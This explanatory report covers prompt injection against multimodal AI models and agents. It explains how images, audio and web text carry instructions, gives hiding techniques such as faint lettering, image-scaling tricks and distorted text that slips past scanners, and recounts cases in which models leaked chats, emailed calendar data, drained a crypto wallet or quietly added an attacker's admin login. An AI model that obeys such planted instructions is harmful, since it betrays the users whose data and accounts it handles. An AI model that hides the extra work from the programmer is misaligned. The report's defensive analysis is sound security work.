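# How vulnerable publicly deployed multimodal AI models are to prompt injection

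## How an image or a recording can carry instructions to a model

Prompt injection is an attack in which an AI model follows instructions in material it should treat as data. The target is usually a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The model's prompt is everything it receives before it replies, and in many products only part of the prompt comes from the user. The rest can include rules from the business that runs the service, a web page, an attached file or an email from someone else. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, dates the discovery to May 2022, when the company Preamble reported the attack privately to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison named it that September.

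Those early cases involved only text. A multimodal model also takes in inputs such as images, sound, video or screenshots, and each gives a stranger another place to leave an instruction. Suppose a tenant photographs a notice in the stairwell and asks an assistant to summarize it. Somebody has written in pen at the bottom of the notice that any AI reading it should leave out the date of the residents' meeting. If the summary omits the date, the injection has worked, and the tenant has no particular reason to suspect it.

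The stairwell case is an indirect injection, in which a third party plants the instruction in a page, file, image or message that the model reads on behalf of an innocent user. In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override the instructions of the developer who made the model or the operator who built a service on it. For example, a customer might send a shop's refund assistant a photograph of a broken kettle beside a card on which they have written that the £50 limit on refunds no longer applies. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse. For example, a user might ask for a forged doctor's note, get a refusal, and then try again with the request written inside a picture.

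Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as prompt injection only when it imitates a source that the model trusts more than the user. The distinction matters to someone deciding whether to let an assistant read their mail, because a model may refuse every forbidden request from its user and still follow a stranger's note in a photograph, or do the reverse.

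### From pixels and sound to tokens

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Software also converts images into vectors, but by a different process.

The first step is often to resize the image. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who send images to Claude models, gives the example of a screen-sized image of 3840 by 2160 pixels, which recent models receive at 2576 by 1449. The model may therefore process a smaller image than the one the user saw, and fine print can become harder to read.

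Next, the software cuts the picture into square patches. Claude's patches measure 28 pixels a side. OpenAI's recent models use 32-pixel patches, so a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, which the company bills as 1,229 tokens.

An encoder, a neural network trained on images, then turns the patches into vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that the encoder compares the patches with one another, so each vector holds local detail and some information about the whole scene. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about this stage in their models, but open models show it in full. In Google's Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an 896-by-896 image becomes a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patch vectors. The model averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain, then converts each to the same length as the vectors that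 represent words.

After that the image vectors and the word vectors go into a single sequence. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) writes the result for a typical model as

(v₁, …, vₙ, t₁, …, tₘ),

with *n* vectors from the picture followed by *m* from the typed request. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement as one stream of tokens, some of them visual, from which the model predicts its reply in the standard way.

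The model can read a photographed word without needing to convert it into characters first, because the vectors for the patches that cover the word keep enough of its shape. Developers want models to read text in images. OpenAI lists this among the uses of image input, and an assistant that could not do it would be useless for menus, receipts and street signs. The same ability lets the assistant read the line written in pen.

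Sound can reach a language model in two ways. In the older design, a separate speech-recognition program transcribes the recording, and the model receives ordinary text. In the newer design, software converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is over time. An audio encoder turns short slices of the spectrogram into vectors, which join the model's input sequence much as image patches do. A video usually enters as a series of still frames, with or without its soundtrack.

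### Why the sequence does not settle who is speaking

Developers try to mark who is speaking by wrapping each part of the prompt in role tags, with separate tags for the operator's standing rules, the user's input and material that a tool has fetched from outside. They also train models to give the operator's rules the most weight and to take no commands from fetched material. The problem is how much a model relies on the tags, but they are present in the sequence, so Rijo goes a little too far in writing that nothing inside it separates standing orders from material to summarise.

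Ye and colleagues measured this in four open models. They wrapped identical passages of text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only what the tag contributed. They then ran it on 200 real conversations in which they had relabelled the user's messages as tool output. If the models identified roles by their tags, the classifier should have given almost no probability to the user. It gave 76 to 88 per cent, which shows that the way the text was written had more influence than the label.

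The same measure predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make a model upload a private file while it summarised a web page, the planted command succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group where it registered least as the user's words, and 70 per cent in the group where it registered most. These experiments used text, so they do not show that words inside a picture confuse a model as much. Models are probably no better at identifying the source of a photographed command than of a typed one, but this is a guess.

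Images pose a further problem that would remain even if models respected the tags more. In Anthropic's sample requests, the image and the typed question are two blocks inside one user message, so the whole stairwell notice, including the pen line, is labelled as coming from the tenant. A screenshot that a program captures for Claude comes back as a tool result, which at least marks it as coming from outside.

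Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers fixed this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never executes what a visitor typed. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token and have no built-in distinction between data and instructions. He recommends assuming that anyone might trick the model into misusing its access, and limiting what it can do.

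Filters are a second line of defence, but images get past the simplest ones. A text filter can check the tenant's typed question against a list of suspicious phrases, but it cannot check the photograph, which contains only pixels. An operator can add a program that transcribes the image first, or a second model that inspects it. Either one helps only to the extent that it reads what the main model reads, and it may miss faint or distorted lettering that the main model picks up. Even a perfect transcript would be hard to filter, because an attacker can reword a command endlessly, and David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases for this reason.

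### The routes in

The simplest method is to write the instruction in the image as readable text, such as a sign, a caption, a cartoon speech bubble or a line of handwriting. This is called typographic injection. It requires no technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model. Its weakness is that the user can read the text too, though people seldom examine all of an image they have just asked a model to describe.

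Other typographic injections use words that people overlook because they are very small or close in colour to the background. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, blended written commands into ordinary photographs so that a viewer would tend to miss them but the model could still read them. Willison also passes on a report from the makers of the Brave browser about "unseeable" instructions in the screenshots that AI browsers take. The smaller or fainter the words are, the more often the model misses them too.

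A perturbation attack makes many small changes to the pixel values of a normal picture or the sound wave of a normal recording. A program tries out changes and keeps those that push the model toward a reply the attacker has chosen. A person sees the same picture, perhaps slightly grainy, or hears the same tune. A filter that transcribes the file won't detect the attack, because the changes contain no words. Finding the right changes normally requires access to the inside of a model, which the companies behind the leading products keep private. An attacker then has to work on an open model and hope that the changes also work on the closed one. Resizing or compressing the file before it reaches the model can make the changes ineffective.

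Speech can carry instructions just as written words in an image can. The instruction might come from a video playing in the room, a voicemail, or another person on a call that an assistant is summarising. If the product transcribes the audio first, a text filter can at least check the words, but a model that takes in sound directly can respond before any transcript exists.

Instructions can also be placed in text attached to a file, such as its name, its caption, the hidden fields that record the camera and date, or the alternative text that web pages supply for blind readers. This text mostly doesn't reach the model through its image input. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their models do not process the metadata of the images they receive, and OpenAI says the same of original file names. The risk comes from the software around the model. For instance, a browsing assistant that reads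 a page's code may copy the alternative text into the prompt, where the model processes it like any other text.

### What companies have released and what an attacker gains

OpenAI added image input to ChatGPT in September 2023 with GPT-4V, and dated the model's safety report, the *GPT‑4V(ision) system card*, 25 September. At that stage a successful injection mostly changed an answer, which could already benefit an attacker. Within three weeks, *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) had also described an image that made ChatGPT leak a conversation to an outside server.

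ChatGPT began accepting voice the same autumn by transcribing it, and in 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o began processing sound directly. Live video and screen sharing followed at the end of that year. With these features, the user no longer chooses each input. Someone who uploads a photograph has at least looked at it, but an open microphone or camera picks up whatever is within range, including things other people put there.

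A larger change came with agents, which are models that use tools to take actions such as browsing, sending email or buying things. A screen-reading agent views screenshots and uses the mouse and keyboard to operate a browser or a whole computer, so every advertisement, review and pop-up on the screen becomes part of its input. Anthropic offered developers an early version of such an agent in October 2024. OpenAI released an agent called Operator in January 2025 and the ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025.

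OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two examples that show how much the stakes depend on what the AI can access. In one, a user asks for help finding an apartment, and an instruction hidden in a listing gets the AI to recommend that listing against the user's wishes. In the other, a user asks an agent to deal with the night's emails, and one of them gets it to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. The two attacks work in much the same way, but the second agent can open a mailbox and send things from it.

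By July 2026 Google had released an agent that books travel and fills in forms without supervision, Rijo reports. If such an agent also has a logged-in session, a mailbox and a means of payment, an attacker who controls it could make purchases and send messages in the user's name. To judge the potential harm, David C advises assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. Willison's narrower test for data theft, which Rijo also describes, is whether an agent has the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way of sending information out. An agent that reads a user's email has the first two as soon as a stranger writes to that user, and it has the third if it can send replies.

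That worst case is an upper limit, because most products add safeguards around the model, such as classifiers that detect attacks, requests for confirmation, and limits on tools. OpenAI, for example, had its agent pause for approval before completing a purchase and let Atlas users run it without logging it in to any site. These safeguards don't eliminate the risk. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's view that these attacks may never be fully solved. A business choosing an agent therefore needs to know how often the attacks succeed.

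### How to count successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which has two forms that are easy to confuse. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios tested in which the attacker succeeds at least once, where a scenario is a fixed task with a fixed goal for the attacker. If testers try 20 attacks on each of 10 scenarios, and 8 of the 200 attempts succeed, spread over 4 scenarios, the rate is 4 per cent per attempt and 40 per cent per scenario.

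Published success rates go by the same name whether they count successful attempts or goals reached. Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, count per attempt: participants in a public competition made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2 per cent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates for jailbreaks usually count goals reached. In one comparison they examined, a method scored 31 per cent with a single response per request, while a rival scored 89 per cent with 392 responses per request, any of which could count as a success.

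So a rate per scenario means little without the attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker gets before the testers score the scenario. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is just under 10 per cent. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that 90 attempts raise it to about 60 per cent, and Chouldechova and colleagues calculate 98 per cent for 392 attempts. The attempts can be spread across many people. An attacker who plants an instruction on a page that 90 people's assistants read gets 90 attempts, although each person faces only one.

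The count also depends on what the testers accept as a success. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to an open model, Llama 2, 100 times each, without disguising them. All 50 requests succeeded at least once when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but half did when another model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. Injections against agents can be easier to score, because testers can check whether the agent took the injected action, such as sending an email.

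Real attempts are seldom independent. An adaptive attacker, human or automated, changes the attack after seeing how the model or its safeguards respond, so the tenth attempt may be far better than the first. But the operator may also notice the failures and block the account. Scenarios also differ in difficulty, which affects how many of them repeated attempts will break. If an attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time in every scenario, 100 attempts on each will break about 63 per cent of them. If it succeeds 10 per cent of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest, the average is still 1 per cent per attempt, but 100 attempts on each will break only about 10 per cent of the scenarios.

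Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from its February 2026 system card, are well below what the formula would give. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, attacks on the model as it used a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent and every scenario equally hard, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79 per cent. Presumably attacks succeeded almost at once in some scenarios and failed on nearly every try in others. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent.

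## Attacks seen on released products

Most of what the public knows about attacks on released products comes from single cases, which people publish because an attack worked or because they caught somebody trying one. These cases don't provide a success rate, which testers can calculate because they make every attempt themselves and record the failures. The earliest cases involving images date from October 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4V.

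### Words in pictures, October 2023

Early users found that GPT-4V would obey instructions written in an image, and Willison collected several of their examples. In the simplest, which Meet Patel shared, the user uploaded a white image with a few lines of black text and asked the model to describe it. The text told the model to stop describing the image and say hello, and the model replied "Hello".

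Riley Goodside got the same result with words that people could not see. He wrote in off-white on a white square and asked the model what was written there. The model replied that it didn't know and mentioned a discount at Sephora, a cosmetics chain, as the hidden words had instructed. Goodside attacked only himself, but an attacker who controlled a single picture could have used this method to put an advertisement in an answer that another user took to be the assistant's own.

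Daniel Feldman put a hidden line on a résumé telling GPT-4 to ignore the rest of the page and recommend hiring the candidate, and the model did so. An attacker could use this against a recruiter who lets a model sort applications, and would only need to control their own résumé, which the recruiter has asked to receive. According to The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image*, Feldman said the trick did not always work and was sensitive to the exact position of the words, but he did not say how often it failed.

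Security researcher Johann Rehberger produced the most serious demonstration, the leaked conversation that Willison reported. The victim uploads a cartoon of a robot during a private chat. The robot's speech bubbles contain legible instructions for the model to summarise the chat, put the summary inside a web address on Rehberger's server, and display that address as an image. When the chat window tries to load the image, it sends a request to Rehberger's server with the summary in the address. His video shows the request arriving in the server's log.

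The leak required both a model that followed the instructions in the cartoon and a chat window that loaded images from any address. OpenAI could have prevented it with an ordinary software change to the chat window, without making the model better at ignoring injected instructions. Rehberger had reported the chat window's behaviour in April 2023, before users could upload images, and it still worked in October. Willison was surprised, because he had assumed that OpenAI would block it.

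In *The Summer of Johann*, a review of Rehberger's 2025 findings, Willison calls this leak a classic attack already seen in dozens of systems. Some products load content only from approved domains, but Willison warns that this defense fails if those include a cloud provider's domain where an attacker can also set up a server.

OpenAI had foreseen part of this. In its safety documentation for GPT-4V, the company described jailbreaks written inside images and concluded that it had to rely on the vision system itself, because a text filter cannot search for them. It also reported that the launch version was less likely to obey such text. The Decoder took the October examples as evidence that the risk remained and guessed that OpenAI had not considered faint lettering.

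The Decoder also included a case with no planted instruction. Andrew Burkard told the model that a photograph of OpenAI's executives was a painting, and it made fun of them, which it was not supposed to do with a photograph of real people. Burkard was the user and wanted the jokes, so this was a jailbreak, and it is little evidence of the risk from planted instructions such as those in doctored résumés. Nobody was harmed in any of the October cases.

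### Better-hidden words, 2025 and 2026

A suspicious user can reveal faint text by zooming in or raising the contrast. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes an attack that avoids this problem by using images in which the words appear only after the product shrinks the file.

When a product shrinks an image, the software calculates each pixel of the small version from a group of neighbouring pixels in the large one. In one common method the group has 16 members, and the new value is a weighted sum,

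*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*x*₁₆,

where each *x* is the brightness of an old pixel and each *w* is its weight. The weights are far from equal. If one pixel has a weight of 0.3, for example, then raising its brightness by 100 steps raises the new pixel by 30, although 15 of the 16 old pixels have not changed and a viewer sees at most a speck. An attacker who knows the weights can adjust the pixels that count most, all over the picture, until letters emerge in the small version. Products use different shrinking methods, so the attacker must find out which one each product uses. Trail of Bits did so with test patterns.

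Security researchers had used the same trick for years against older image-recognition systems, which accepted only one size of picture. With language models, the hidden picture could now contain instructions.

In the main demonstration, the user gives a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for programmers. The user has connected the tool to Zapier, a service that links apps, using a standard configuration that approves every action without asking. Shrinking the image reveals instructions to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker, and the model follows them. The attacker controls only the image. The researchers staged the theft and reported no real victims.

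Trail of Bits also made its attack with shrunken images work on Gemini's website and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Google's Vertex AI Studio for developers, and Genspark, an agent from another company. In Vertex AI Studio, the user could look at the image and miss the attack, because the screen showed the full-size original while the model received the shrunken version.

Trail of Bits advised developers to limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or at least to show users the version the model receives. It considered it a stronger defence to require the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This would have stopped the calendar theft no matter how the instruction had arrived. Trail of Bits reported no reply or fix from Google.

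The attack might also work on audio, which software converts and compresses before passing it to a model. Trail of Bits left voice products for future work. The abstract for *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, lists audio conversion among the steps that could let an injection in, but it names no voice product that had been attacked this way.

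Attackers can target AI browsers by putting an image on a web page, so the user never has to upload it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib tested Comet, Perplexity's browser, whose assistant can answer questions about a screenshot of the current page. They placed an image on a web page with an instruction for the assistant to use its browser tools for the attacker, written in lettering nearly the same shade as the background. When the user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet passed the hidden words to its language model without separating them from the user's question. If the user has signed in to a bank or a mailbox, those tools could reach those accounts, though the researchers did not report a theft from anyone.

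The researchers suspected that a separate program had transcribed the screenshot but could not confirm it, because Perplexity does not publish Comet's code. Whether it did affects how the flaw can be fixed, because a text filter can check a transcript but not a screenshot.

Chaikin and Sahib found a simpler fault in Fellou, another AI browser. Fellou resisted some hidden instructions but treated a page's visible text as trusted input. It sent that text to its model as soon as the user asked it to open the site, so an attacker only had to get a user to ask for a malicious site. The attack used text and no images.

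Two researchers at Brave reported their findings to Fellou's makers on 20 August 2025 and to Perplexity on 1 October, then published both on 21 October without recording a fix for either. Brave makes a competing browser and was planning its own AI features, so the researchers had a commercial reason to scrutinize rivals. But they also recommended that browsers keep AI browsing separate from ordinary browsing and start it only when the user asks, a precaution that would apply to Brave as well.

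In July 2026 the security company DeepKeep announced "InkJect", which it called a new class of vulnerability. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) gives the company's account, in which a programmer asks a model to add a simple information page to a website, using material in a public code repository. An attacker has put an image in the repository with nearly invisible instructions in it. The model adds the page, but also a login system with an administrator account that the attacker can use. The programmer gets no sign that the model has done more than they asked.

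These claims come from DeepKeep, which sells protection against this kind of attack. It reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2 were susceptible, and that success varied among them. Davison's article gives no success rates. It says that DeepKeep informed both developers but does not mention a fix. Hiding text in white on a white background was a nearly three-year-old technique by then. The newer part is the delivery through an image in the repository that the programmer never opens and may not know is there.

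DeepKeep also claimed that slanting or distorting the lettering was enough to defeat the scanners that transcribe images, while the models could still read it. According to Yossi Altevet, the company's chief technology officer, some models that recognised and refused an attack in typed text carried it out when the same instruction came in an image. If others confirm this, testing a model only with typed attacks would not show how well it resists attacks in images. Confirming it would take controlled experiments with the same instruction in both forms, and DeepKeep's announcement did not include such figures.

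### Agents in the summer of 2026

Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had compromised AI agents in about ten days. One of them, Manifold Security, examined Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model work in the user's browser. The extension has nine built-in tasks, which start when the user clicks. Manifold found that it never checked whether a person had clicked, so any other extension in the same browser could fake a click and get Claude to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking, since they would see nothing happen.

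In this attack, the software around Claude accepted a forged click. Strictly speaking, that is not prompt injection, because Claude did not mistake text on a page for an instruction. A model that ignored every planted instruction would have been just as exposed. The attacker also has to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser, which is harder than putting text on a web page. The two risks need different fixes, so a business would benefit from treating them separately.

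The security company Adversa AI, in its summary of Constantin's article, lists ChatGPT connectors and memory poisoning among the other targets. Connectors link the assistant to outside accounts, such as a mailbox. Memory poisoning means planting false information in the notes an assistant keeps between conversations, so that an attack can affect what it does in later ones.

On 5 August the research group Zenity Labs presented a broader attack at the Black Hat conference. Callahan reported for the news site Forkast that Zenity hid instructions in a web page and took over five AI browsing products that visited it: Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Microsoft Edge. The user did not have to click or download anything. Browsers ordinarily stop one site from reading the user's data on another, a rule known as the same-origin policy. An agent that carries information between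 sites for the user has to work across that boundary, so a page that controls the agent can cross it too. Callahan adds that some of the companies declined to patch the problem, perhaps because they saw no fix that would leave the product useful.

In Zenity's case, the attacker controlled the contents of a page, as in the attack on Fellou. An attacker who can put text on a page that an agent reads has little reason to put it in an image instead. Images become useful when a filter checks the text, when the agent works only from screenshots, or when the attacker can supply a file but not a page. This may be why images were prominent in the early demonstrations, when a chat window took in little else from outside, and are less prominent in demonstrations against agents.

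### Attempts by criminals

On 4 May 2026, a user of the social network X obtained 3 billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency, from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the network. Reports valued the tokens at between $150,000 and $200,000.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* sets out the reported steps. The user sent Grok's wallet a digital membership card for Bankr, a service whose bot, Bankrbot, trades cryptocurrency on command. The user then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass the result to Bankrbot. The decoded message was an order to transfer the tokens to a particular wallet. Grok published the translation, Bankrbot carried out the order, and the recipient sold the tokens soon afterwards.

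Grok's mistake was small, since translating Morse code is an ordinary request. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the danger came at the next step, when Bankrbot, which watched public posts for commands, treated Grok's words as a valid one. CryptoSlate could not examine the original post because someone had deleted it. The attack arrived as text, but the Morse code hid the command as a picture does in other attacks, so a filter looking for suspicious English would have found none until Grok translated the message.

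OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) classes the case as realised harm. The lasting loss is less clear, since the AI Incident Database records that linked funds were later "returned or converted".

There is much weaker evidence of harm from other criminal activity. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which the security company published by early July 2026, describes two campaigns on real websites. One site posed as the documentation for a software library. The attacker used tricks to raise it in search results, so that an AI agent looking for help with a programming task might find it. In text outside the visible area of the page and in data meant for search engines, the attacker told the agent that it had to buy a $3 licence key to clear an error. The page accepted payment by card or cryptocurrency and returned a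 fake key. Zscaler traced similar sites through ten code repositories that the same attacker controlled.

The instructions were all text. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the $3 the page demanded, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier scams. The site showed human visitors the same payment options, so even a $3 payment would not have proved that an agent made it.

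Zscaler then built its own agent with a payment tool and, deliberately, no spending limit. It ran the agent against the site with 26 language models, in an isolated test with no real money. Four of the models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler did not report how often each model would pay on repeated visits. Google's own Gemini products also have different safeguards from those in Zscaler's agent.

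The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text telling models to recommend the fake site as the real one. Whether this worked depended heavily on what else the models were given. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, none of the 26 models mistook the fake site for it. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site as genuine when it received other web pages but not the real address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it received only the fake site.

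Incident records can overstate such findings. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in a public monitor, states that the two campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report shows payments only in the company's own test. Counting the monitor's entries would therefore give two thefts, in May and July, when the evidence supports only one.

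Criminals have also tried prompt injection by email. On 7 October 2026, the security company Barracuda published an analysis of phishing emails with separate lures for the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the recipient saw what looked like internal correspondence, with a locked attachment and its password. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malicious software. Invisible text in the same email could get an assistant summarising the inbox to describe the email as legitimate or urgent. A recipient who had learned to distrust odd emails might still trust the summary.

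Barracuda found the emails in circulation but did not say how many, or whether any assistant had followed their instructions. It also described an invoice with hidden text meant to make the assistant's summary include a false task, telling an employee to change a supplier's bank details, and a résumé with hidden text asking a screening tool for a score of 10 out of 10. The résumé uses the trick Feldman demonstrated in 2023, but puts the instruction in invisible text instead of a picture.

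Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from July 2026, reports that members of closed criminal forums were advertising tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, at prices from about $150 a month. Calendar invitations are well suited to this because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts, and an assistant may read them without the user doing anything. The sellers also planned to put instructions into online advertisements, including in the alternative text of images. An agent reads that text from the page's code, so this is a text attack even though the text is attached to an image.

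An advertisement for a tool shows that the seller expects buyers, but not that the tool works. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process the instruction in one sample PDF, because of where the seller had put it. Its researchers had not seen hidden-text emails in regular or large-scale use. They reasoned that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people is still so profitable. This assessment is more persuasive than a warning would have been, because Proofpoint sells email security and could benefit from overstating the threat.

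The nearest thing to a criminal image attack is a scam page reported in December 2025 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The page advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. Its author included 24 prompt injections to make AI systems that check advertisements approve it. Most were disguised in the page's text or code. At least one had the browser draw the words as pixels, so that a checker working from a screenshot might read them even if one working from the code did not.

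The page's 24 injections gave its author 24 attempts in a single visit, but these were probably not independent, because a checker that recognises one crude command may treat the whole page as suspect. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such a page had deceived a working ad checker.

### Counting injections on the web

Two organisations have looked for injections across large parts of the web. The larger search, Google's from April 2026, used Common Crawl, a public archive that saves between 2 and 3 billion web pages a month. Software picked out pages with phrases common in prompt injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. Most of the matches were articles explaining prompt injection, so Google's Gemini model then classified each passage by purpose, and people reviewed the results.

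Many of the real injections were harmless. Some site owners asked AI systems reading their pages to change their tone for a joke, or to add useful context to a summary. Others wanted their business recommended ahead of competitors, or tried to keep AI away, in one case by luring it to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were designed to steal data, and several contained commands to delete the files on a user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and found little sign that attackers had adopted the stronger methods researchers published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared these findings with a separate study by the security company Forcepoint, which also found a mix of harmless and malicious instructions.

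Google repeated the scan on several monthly archives and found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000, a difference that would matter to a company deciding how much to spend on protection.

Unit 42 published its wider findings in March 2026, based on Palo Alto Networks' monitoring, and described 12 cases in detail. The most common aim, at 28.6 per cent, was to make an AI produce something irrelevant. For example, one blogger had asked for the word "cabbage" five million times. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2 per cent, and attempts at unauthorised payments 6.2 per cent. Of the injections, 37.8 per cent were in plain visible text. Unit 42 did not state how many pages it had found.

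Unit 42 concluded that attackers were actively using web injections as weapons, while Google described pranks and experiments after looking at similar material a month later. Much of the difference arises because Unit 42 could not see which injections worked, so it graded the severity of each by what its author appeared to want. It rates a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database as critical even if no model in use would obey it. Google's reading seems better for judging the danger to users in early 2026, because it accounts for how crude most of the attempts were.

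The results of the two searches cannot simply be added to other firms' findings, because two companies found the same operation. In March, Unit 42 listed a running-shoe website that tried to make agents buy a pair. In July, Zscaler included the same website among the addresses it connected to the fake software library.

### Why few known incidents could mean two things

If Rehberger's server received a private conversation, then ChatGPT in October 2023 could leak a conversation through a picture, however many other uploads were safe. A criminal's web page shows that somebody thought an attack worth trying. These reports rarely count failed attempts, so they usually can't be used to calculate a success rate. Researchers may try many images before one works, and they have little reason to publish the rest. Nobody outside the companies knows how many ordinary pictures and pages the same products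 handled safely. The products also change, so an attack that works one month may fail the next without any announcement.

The shortage of known victims is harder to interpret. The expected number of known incidents is

*N* × *s* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of attempts that reach a product, *s* is the share that succeed, and *d* is the share of successes that someone notices and makes public. Suppose that 2 per cent of attempts succeed. One known incident could come from 50 attempts if every success becomes public. It could equally come from 10,000 attempts and 200 successes if only one success in 200 does. The public record would look the same, although the second world has 200 times as many victims.

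Some evidence suggests that *N* is small. Proofpoint watches criminals' email and forums, and Google searched billions of pages, so both could find attempts that no victim had reported. Neither found large numbers of capable attackers. Google's explanation is that criminals had little to gain, because AI systems used to be poor at carrying out harmful actions reliably even after an attack had worked. It expects that to change as agents improve and attackers automate their work.

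But *d* is probably small as well. A successful injection often leaves an answer that looks normal. A recruiter who reads that a candidate is excellent has no reason to suspect the résumé, and an employee who pays a false invoice may never learn that the assistant's summary was part of the fraud. The company that runs the assistant may have logs that would show what happened, but someone must think to check them, and the company gains little by publishing what it finds. The Grok theft was unusually easy to notice because both bots worked in public on X and anyone could follow the tokens on a public ledger, which would not be true of a theft from a private mailbox.

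The evidence that *N* is small is even weaker for images and sound. Google searched the text of web pages and left out most social media, where people post many pictures and recordings. Its count would not have risen if criminals had started hiding instructions in photographs.

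## Laboratory experiments with images, sound and video

Laboratory experiments can supply the success rates that are missing from the public record. Researchers usually plant an attack in a set of pictures or recordings, submit each one to a model, often with an ordinary question, and check whether the reply does what the attacker intended. The success rate depends heavily on which model they chose, how much the attacker knew, what the user asked and which replies counted as a success.

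### Instructions written in pictures

Nagaraja and colleagues first tested visible written instructions on GPT-4-turbo. They put 12 differently worded commands into everyday photographs in bright purple letters. An attempt succeeded if the model replied with the meaningless string of letters that the command asked for instead of describing the photograph. The weakest wording succeeded 73 per cent of the time, and two wordings succeeded every time.

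Hiding the words made the attack much less successful. Across five small sizes of purple lettering, the success rate fell from 38 per cent at the largest to zero at the smallest. Matching each letter to the patch of photograph beneath it gave 25 per cent at best, and blending the letters in pixel by pixel gave 10 per cent. The best method used a single colour for the whole text, close to the average colour of a plain area such as a pavement. It reached 41 per cent, and changing the wording raised this to 64 per cent with the same colour and position.

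The 64 per cent is therefore the best result from many combinations. The model, which OpenAI had introduced in late 2023, was already old when the paper came out in March 2026. The researchers also sent each photograph without a question, so the model had to guess what the sender wanted, and a command written in the picture was a reasonable guess. In most products the user asks for something, which gives the model another instruction to follow besides the planted command. The samples were probably small too. The tests of letter size used 100 queries per wording, or 20 photographs at five queries each.

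In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to describe images from 18 patients, each showing a confirmed cancer. In 594 attacks they added a competing instruction to say that the organ looked healthy, and a physician checked whether each reply mentioned the cancer. In practice, the attacker could be anyone able to alter a scan on its way from an outside clinic to a hospital.

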